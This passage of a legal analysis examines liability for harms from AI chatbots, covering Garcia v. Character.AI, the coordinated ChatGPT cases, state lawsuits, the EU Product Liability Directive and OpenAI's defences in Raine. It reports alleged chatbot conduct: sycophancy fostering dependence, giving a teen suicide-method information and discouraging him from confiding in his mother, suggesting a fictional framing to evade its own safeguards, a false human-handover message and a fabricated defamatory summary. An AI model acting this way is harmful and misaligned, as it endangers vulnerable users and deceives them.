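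Conway also let the claims against Google proceed. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and specialised computing services to the app, which could make Google liable as the maker of a component. Garcia also alleged that Google knew of the danger when it helped, because its employees had warned in internal research that people might read too much into a chatbot's words. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider evidence of what Google had done about those warnings. Still, the ruling suggests that a developer that supplies a model to a companion app, and is closely involved in building the app, may be liable for the harm it causes.

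In July 2025 Conway declined to clear the way for an immediate appeal, according to the National Law Review. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to "a mediated settlement in principle", Dawn reported. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News, which said the terms were not immediately available. After the settlement, Conway's view that the app is a product remains an early ruling by one trial judge that other courts may follow or ignore.

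### Product or service

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". Strict liability traditionally covers products and not services, so this description would defeat a strict product liability claim if a court accepted it, according to a May 2026 analysis in the National Law Review.

Courts have taken different approaches to whether social media is a product. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a California court found Facebook closer to a service than a product. A federal court in the same state declined to classify whole platforms and asked whether each challenged function resembled a product. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) places *Garcia* among the cases that take this second approach. The function-by-function approach fits chatbots better, because a memory setting or an age check works like part of a product even if the conversation around it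 feels like a service.

The word "decisive" also exaggerates what OpenAI would gain, as the K.G.M. litigation shows. K.G.M., a young woman, accused social media companies of addicting her as a child. In 2023, the California judge overseeing her case and many similar ones ruled that the platforms were not products under product liability law, but let negligence claims continue. Snap and TikTok settled shortly before the trial, according to the Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026). In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million, half of it as punishment.

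Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* says that the jury "applied product liability logic to algorithmic design". The jury's reasoning fits that description, but the legal claim was not for product liability. If OpenAI persuades a court that ChatGPT is a service, it will escape strict liability but still face negligence claims over the same design choices. Calling ChatGPT a service could also expose OpenAI to other kinds of claims. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence, a claim that treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services.

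The verdict shows that a jury can accept that an app's design choices injured a young user. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because features such as endless feeds and autoplay work the same way whatever the posts say, while a chatbot's design affects people mainly through what it writes to them.

### Testing the line between design and content

Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* notes that courts typically do not treat ideas and expressions as products. Someone who sues over a chatbot therefore has to argue that its design caused the harm. Sycophancy is a matter of both design and content, unlike the lack of an age check, which is clearly design, or an essay praising a dangerous diet, which is content.

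Conway's reasoning does not settle the matter. If a claim concerns design whenever a harmful conversation could not have happened without a design choice, every claim qualifies, because training shapes every sentence a chatbot writes. A better test is whether the company could fix the problem without favoring some ideas over others. Sycophancy mostly passes this test, because a flattering model agrees with both users who fear vaccines and users who trust them, and a developer that stops rewarding agreement changes the model's replies to both groups.

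The same difficulty arises when a particular user sues. Bea's lawyers would have to read the chatbot's replies to the jury and argue that it should have disagreed with her. That argument is manageable if she believed in a plot that did not exist. But if the chatbot had encouraged her to leave her husband or her church, the jury would have to decide which opinions a chatbot may support. A sycophancy claim is therefore closest to a claim about design when the evidence concerns how often the model agrees with mistaken users and the proposed remedy is different training or testing instead of a list of forbidden replies.

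Charbel Habib's lawsuit against OpenAI combines claims about content with claims about design. His 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide in April 2026 after long conversations with ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, Habib says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT introduced existential ideas unprompted and romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. It also alleges that ChatGPT kept talking after Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts, and helped him schedule posts for after his death. Library books contain the same ideas about the Stoics, so a claim based on those ideas alone would be close to a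 claim against a book. The allegation that ChatGPT did not recognise an emergency is about its design.

### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 US law, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. People libelled in a Facebook post therefore generally cannot sue Facebook. But the law does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating the information, and OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies. For this reason, the defence is unlikely to succeed, according to the National Law Review analysis, though no appeals court has settled the question for chatbots.

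The defence might work better in borderline cases, such as when a chatbot copies a passage from a web page or plays a character that another user created. But Garcia alleged that even user-made characters on Character.AI depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

A company that invokes Section 230 by saying a chatbot's reply is someone else's information also weakens any free-speech defence that treats the reply as the company's own speech. The defendants in *Garcia* avoided this problem by relying on their users' right to receive speech. According to Mondaq, courts in social media cases increasingly separate claims over users' posts, which Section 230 bars, from claims over a platform's own design choices and failures to warn. A chatbot company would therefore probably face the design claims even if Section 230 protected it from claims over some of the chatbot's words.

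### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

Most private lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT conversations are in California's state courts, and one judge in San Francisco now manages many of them together. The proceeding (Judicial Council number 5431) began on 3 February 2026 with the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), in which Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate the cases and listed twelve. OpenAI supported the request, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, who had already brought their own suits, opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases until a judge was in place to manage them.

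The plaintiffs who made the request allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence. They point to its stored memory of intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, tendency to prolong conversations and availability at any hour. All of these except perhaps sycophancy are features rather than messages, and the plaintiffs presumably chose them for that reason. In the order, Murphy found only that the cases are complex and suitable for coordination, without assessing the allegations.

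Progress since then has mostly been organisational. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team in August 2026, and names Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, and the parties still disputed whether ChatGPT is a product. According to the San Francisco Focal, the families argue that choosing to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design defect, while OpenAI maintains that it provides a service.

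Coordination lets one judge rule once on questions that the cases share, such as what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o. Proof that GPT-4o was too sycophantic would help every plaintiff, but each would still have to show that the sycophancy contributed to their own injury.

Federal courts are considering some of the same issues. In April 2026, Judge Seeborg let a suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a related state case (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). The ruling covered where the dispute could proceed, not whether OpenAI was liable. In Florida, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She answered in October that the First Amendment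 does not shield the company's conduct, Law360 reports.

### Lawsuits by the states

State attorneys general can sue companies that mislead consumers. They usually don't have to prove that a product injured a particular person, which is the hardest thing to prove in the private cases.

The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The complaint accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT, and blames it for aiding mass shooters, encouraging suicides, weakening users' critical thinking and addicting children. Rinkerman (2026) describes the suit as the first by a state and notes that Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI.

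Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states filed separately but share lawyers and long identical passages. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to build dependence. Oregon sued in November.

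The states cite different kinds of statements. A promise that a product is "trustworthy and reliable" may be too vague to be legally misleading. OpenAI's pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research was more specific, but few parents are likely to have chosen a chatbot because of it. The app's age rating of 12+ or 13+ looks like the most promising basis for a claim, because parents use such ratings to decide what their children may install, but the states would still have to show that the rating was misleading.

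A deception case can also succeed without making the chatbot safer. If OpenAI had described the risks of dependence accurately, it could rebut much of the states' main charge, even if its users became just as dependent. The states can ask for changes to the product as part of a remedy or settlement, but their legal theory is strongest when it addresses what the company told people.

### The European Union's new rules

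A new EU Product Liability Directive replaces the rules of 1985 from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, and it applies only to products that go on the market afterwards. ChatGPT has been available since 2022, but under the directive's preamble, a substantially modified product counts as newly released. A major new model would probably count as substantially modified, though a small update might not.

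The directive defines software as a product, which avoids the American argument over whether it is a product or a service. The preamble includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet. Liability is strict, so an injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A company cannot escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after release if the cause was a software update under its control.

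The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A psychosis that a chatbot made worse could therefore qualify without any physical injury, whereas it could not under the New York rule in the DraftKings case. Loneliness or a broken friendship would not qualify under the directive.

Its rules on evidence could matter even more to victims of slow harms, because the company holds most of the records. Once claimants present enough evidence to make their case plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

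If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

They help most when the evidence exists but the claimant can't obtain or interpret it. Nobody has yet reliably measured the relative risk of psychosis associated with chatbot use, so it is unclear which injuries "typically" result from sycophancy. Disclosure might eventually provide this evidence if it gives experts access to companies' own studies of long conversations.

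European courts will also have to separate design from content, because the directive's preamble says information is not a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old rules, a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, a court would have to decide whether the user's injury came from information or from faulty software.

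## Legal defences that place the harm with the user

Even if a chatbot was defective, its maker can argue that the user caused the harm. Some versions of this argument would defeat a lawsuit, while others would only reduce what the company pays. OpenAI makes several of them in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the case over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. No court has yet decided whether these arguments succeed.

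### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon confided in it about anxiety and suicidal thoughts. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about suicide methods and advised him not to open up to his mother. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. He died on 11 April 2025 after several earlier attempts.

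The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored his messages as he sent them. Of the 377 it flagged for self-harm, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. A photograph of his preparations that he sent shortly before his death scored 0%. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text.

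By April, Adam was having more than 300 chats a day, so roughly 1% of his messages were setting off a flag. The warning was in the trend, so the allegation that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations is important to the parents' case. If OpenAI's systems produced the scores at the time, as the complaint alleges, the company had a warning. But if someone produced them later by running the messages through OpenAI's moderation tool, they show only what the company could have known.

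OpenAI answered in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI said that Adam had shown risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it people were ignoring his cries for help. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted only selected parts of his chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

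Both sides' figures could be right. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, and those mentions could include the 100 referrals cited by the defence. A jury would need to know what followed each referral. In one exchange in the complaint, ChatGPT offered crisis resources, Adam replied that he was "building a character", and ChatGPT then answered his question about a method.

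### Misuse and evaded safeguards

OpenAI argues that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death. Its filing, quoted in *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025), also calls his use "unauthorised", "unintended" and "unforeseeable". According to Gizmodo, the rules he allegedly broke prohibited using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and getting around its safety measures.

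In California, a user's misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and so counts as the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages awarded. OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen suicidal users, because it had written a rule about them and trained its models to respond to them.

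The claim that Adam evaded the safeguards is more serious, since a company has less control over a user who lies to it. But the complaint alleges that ChatGPT suggested the lie by telling Adam it could help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", and that he gave that kind of reason soon afterwards. The lie was also one short sentence. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states suing OpenAI similarly complain that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent. A jury might reasonably treat such an easily evaded safeguard as part of the defect.

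OpenAI also cites a clause in its terms under which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. The clause is weak as a contract term against a 16-year-old, because California lets minors cancel most of their contracts. If a minor dies, the heirs or the estate's representative can cancel them. Even if the contract were cancelled, OpenAI could still argue that Adam was at fault for deceiving the chatbot. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replies that Adam used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

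### The user's own act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a *superseding cause*, meaning a free and independent decision that replaced the defendant's carelessness as the legal cause of the death. Under this rule, if a careless driver injured a woman who became depressed and killed herself a year later, the driver would owe damages for her injuries but not for her death.

One exception applies when the defendant's wrongdoing left the person unable to resist the impulse to die. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court accepted this exception for negligence. It also held that someone who intentionally causes serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide even if the person who died could have resisted the impulse. That second holding could matter in *Shamblin v. OpenAI*. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the parents of a 23-year-old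 allege that OpenAI deliberately aided or encouraged his suicide through ChatGPT's design. They would have to prove the company's intent, which is much harder than proving that the chatbot's words were harmful.

Another exception covers hospitals, jails and others with a special duty to protect the person. The California Supreme Court refused to extend that duty to church counsellors in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), after a young man they had counselled killed himself. OpenAI could argue that it has even less of a duty to its users than a pastor has to someone he meets face to face. The best reply is that the claim in *Nally* was mainly about a failure to send the man to a psychiatrist, while Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT actively made things worse. A company also owes its customers a reasonably safe product even if it has no special relationship with them.

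Foreseeability weakens the traditional rule further. Under the modern approach, an act does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unwatched cannot use the patient's suicide as a defence. Similarly, if OpenAI was careless because its chatbot might encourage suicidal users, a suicide is the kind of result it should have guarded against.

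The evidence of what OpenAI foresaw is uneven. Tuquero (2025), writing for PolitiFact, quotes a report from before Adam's death in which OpenAI warned that users might form social relationships with the AI and need less human contact. That is evidence that OpenAI foresaw dependence, but not that it foresaw suicide. The complaint also cites tests in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on single prompts about self-harm instructions but 73.5% in longer dialogues. OpenAI published the second figure in August 2025, four months after Adam died, so it is good evidence that the weakness existed but not that the company knew about it in time. The flags on Adam's account would be more direct evidence of what OpenAI knew, if it had them at the time.

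Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts raise the separate question of whether he would have died anyway. The complaint itself quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* explains, California requires the wrongful act to have been a "substantial factor" in the death, but not necessarily the only one, and a company can't escape liability merely because the person it harmed was unusually vulnerable. Since nobody has measured the relative risk of suicide among chatbot users, both sides will have to rely on the transcripts and experts' opinions about them.

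### The user was warned

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* partly because of its warnings. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open links, but then invented a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money. Riehl doubted the summary, soon established that it was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

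In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, partly because ChatGPT and OpenAI's terms warned of such errors. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he could not recover damages. Each of these grounds was enough to decide the case.

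The ruling helps OpenAI less in cases about slow harms. Defamation depends on how a reader understands a statement, so a warning about false statements is directly relevant to the claim. Riehl also remained sceptical and could check the summary against the lawsuit. Adam had no similar source to check against when ChatGPT presented itself as the one who truly understood him, and a delusional user may no longer want to check.

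A company can also undermine its own warnings. Tuquero notes that in August 2025 OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as being like "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence". A user who also sees a notice about mistakes gets conflicting messages about how far to trust the product, and the chatbot's warm replies reinforce the promotional one. In *Shamblin*, the parents allege that ChatGPT sent their son a safety message saying a human would take over, then continued the conversation itself. If that is true, the warning system gave him false reassurance.

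Under American product law, a warning generally does not replace a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. A disclaimer helps the company more when it is specific and timely and an adult ignores it. If a chatbot tells a healthy man to ask his doctor before changing his dose, and he changes it anyway, a jury could put much of the fault on him.

### The machine acted by itself

Companies might also argue that nobody is responsible because the AI acted autonomously. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A British Columbia tribunal understood Air Canada to be making a similar argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

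California has since barred the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. It applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it covers both the company that trains a model and one that builds an app with it.

Under AB 316, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the statute does not make companies strictly liable for what their models write. In the hypothetical case of Bea, who stopped her medication after a chatbot endorsed her suspicion about it, the company could not defend itself by saying that the model produced the reply on its own. It could still argue that it had no reason to expect such a reply, that Bea would have stopped anyway, or that she should have called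 her doctor.

California's statute also does not affect OpenAI's main arguments in *Raine*, because OpenAI blames Adam and not the model. The statute may matter more for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also allege in their lawsuits that agents committed computer crimes or acted against users' intentions, and that Iowa has a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of agents. But those suits are in other states' courts, where California's statute would not normally apply.

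### When someone else is hurt

Someone murdered by a chatbot user never accepted the chatbot's terms or saw its warnings, so the company can't blame the victim. It can still blame the user and argue that it had no duty to stop him. American law generally doesn't require anyone to control another person's behaviour, or to warn others about it, unless a special relationship exists. The best-known exception in California comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires therapists to take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten.

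The Soelberg cases involve both kinds of victim. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. First County Bank, which represents his mother's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court, and that case is now part of the coordinated proceeding. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, in *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*.

Judge Seeborg let the federal case continue in April 2026. According to Daily Journal, he found that the cases overlapped too little to justify deferring to the other litigation, partly because the alleged harms included both suicide and violence against someone else. He observed that the risks a company knows about may differ between self-harm and harm to others, which could help OpenAI in one case and hurt it in the other. For example, evidence that ChatGPT endangered suicidal users would not automatically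 prove that OpenAI should have expected one of them to kill a relative.

The lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University tests the question of duty more directly. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss it, Law360 reports. The company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. That is a strong answer to a claim that it should have called the police, but a weaker answer to the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, which accuses the company of contributing to the danger. On that claim, the widow who is suing would still have to show that an attack was a foreseeable result of how OpenAI designed the product. OpenAI can hardly say it knew nothing in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its reviewers had read the attacker's conversations.

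A court can sometimes act before it decides who is to blame. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI anonymously, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order. Kahn also ordered the company to give the woman's lawyers the chat logs within four days.

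She alleges OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. The next day, a human reviewer allegedly decided this was a mistake and restored the account, although the chats named people he was targeting. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation, but she says she had already sent the company a notice of abuse. If she is right, OpenAI had two warnings about this particular man. Kahn did not have to settle that dispute to grant the order, which protected her for three weeks and placed little burden on OpenAI.

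### Dividing the loss

When both the company and the user are at fault, most American states divide the loss by comparative fault, with a jury assigning each party a percentage of the fault. In California, if the loss is $10 million and the user bears 30% of the fault, the award is reduced to $7 million. California applies this rule in both negligence and strict liability cases, including when the user has died and the family is suing.

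The same percentages can produce very different awards in other states. The table shows how much of a $10 million loss a plaintiff would recover in a negligence case.

| Rule | User 30% at fault | User 50% at fault | User 60% at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Award falls by the user's share (California) | $7 million | $5 million | $4 million |
| No award if the user's share is above 50% (Florida, Texas) | $7 million | $5 million | Nothing |
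| No award if the user's share is 50% or more (Georgia) | $7 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| No award if the user is at fault at all (Virginia) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Other people's fault can further reduce what the company owes. In California, a defendant pays only its own share of non-financial losses, such as grief and the loss of a loved one's company, but may have to pay other defendants' shares of financial losses. Suppose the $10 million consists of $1 million in financial losses and $9 million in non-financial losses, and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the chatbot company, 30% to the user and 20% to a website that also encouraged him. The company then owes up to $700,000 for the financial losses and $4.5 million for the non-financial losses, a total of up to $5.2 million. When a child dies, most of the loss is not financial, so a company has good reason to argue that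 others share the fault.

This rule could matter even more after a killing. If a California jury put 80% of the fault on the killer and 20% on the company, the company would owe at most $2.8 million of the same $10 million, even though the victim had done nothing wrong. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a Walmart car park, Florida's Supreme Court refused to let a careless business reduce its share by pointing to the gunman's intentional crime. Florida later changed the rule for property owners. If the older rule still applies to chatbot companies, OpenAI could owe the full amount in Florida but only about a quarter of it in California.

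### Setting the figure for a child or a person in psychosis

Jurors have no formula for reaching 30%. They compare how far each side fell short of reasonable care. California compares a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience. In Adam's case, jurors should not count his despair as carelessness, but they would have to consider what a careful 16-year-old would have understood about ChatGPT, including that a false story could get him an answer it should not give.

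Fault is harder to judge when the user has psychosis. When a person with a mental illness injures someone else, courts usually hold them to the standard of a healthy adult. Many courts are more lenient when the ill person is the one hurt, but a jury may still struggle to decide what reasonable care means for someone who believes their doctor is poisoning them. One approach is to count only what the person did while well, so Bea might bear some fault if she had ignored her doctor's specific advice, given while she was well, to stay off the chatbot.

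In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), the New Jersey Supreme Court went further and refused to reduce the award of a suicidal patient who had jumped from a hospital window, because the hospital's duty included protecting her from harming herself. Applied to a chatbot company, the same reasoning would cut the user's share of fault from 30% to zero and add $3 million to the damages the company owes.

The comparison with a hospital is too demanding for a company that knows nothing about a particular user. It becomes much fairer once the company's own system has identified that user as in danger, because the user's inability to protect themselves is then the reason the company needs to act. A jury could therefore assign an adult a substantial share of the fault for early choices and little or none for what happened after the system identified the danger. The hardest fact to agree on would be when the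 person could no longer doubt what the chatbot told them.
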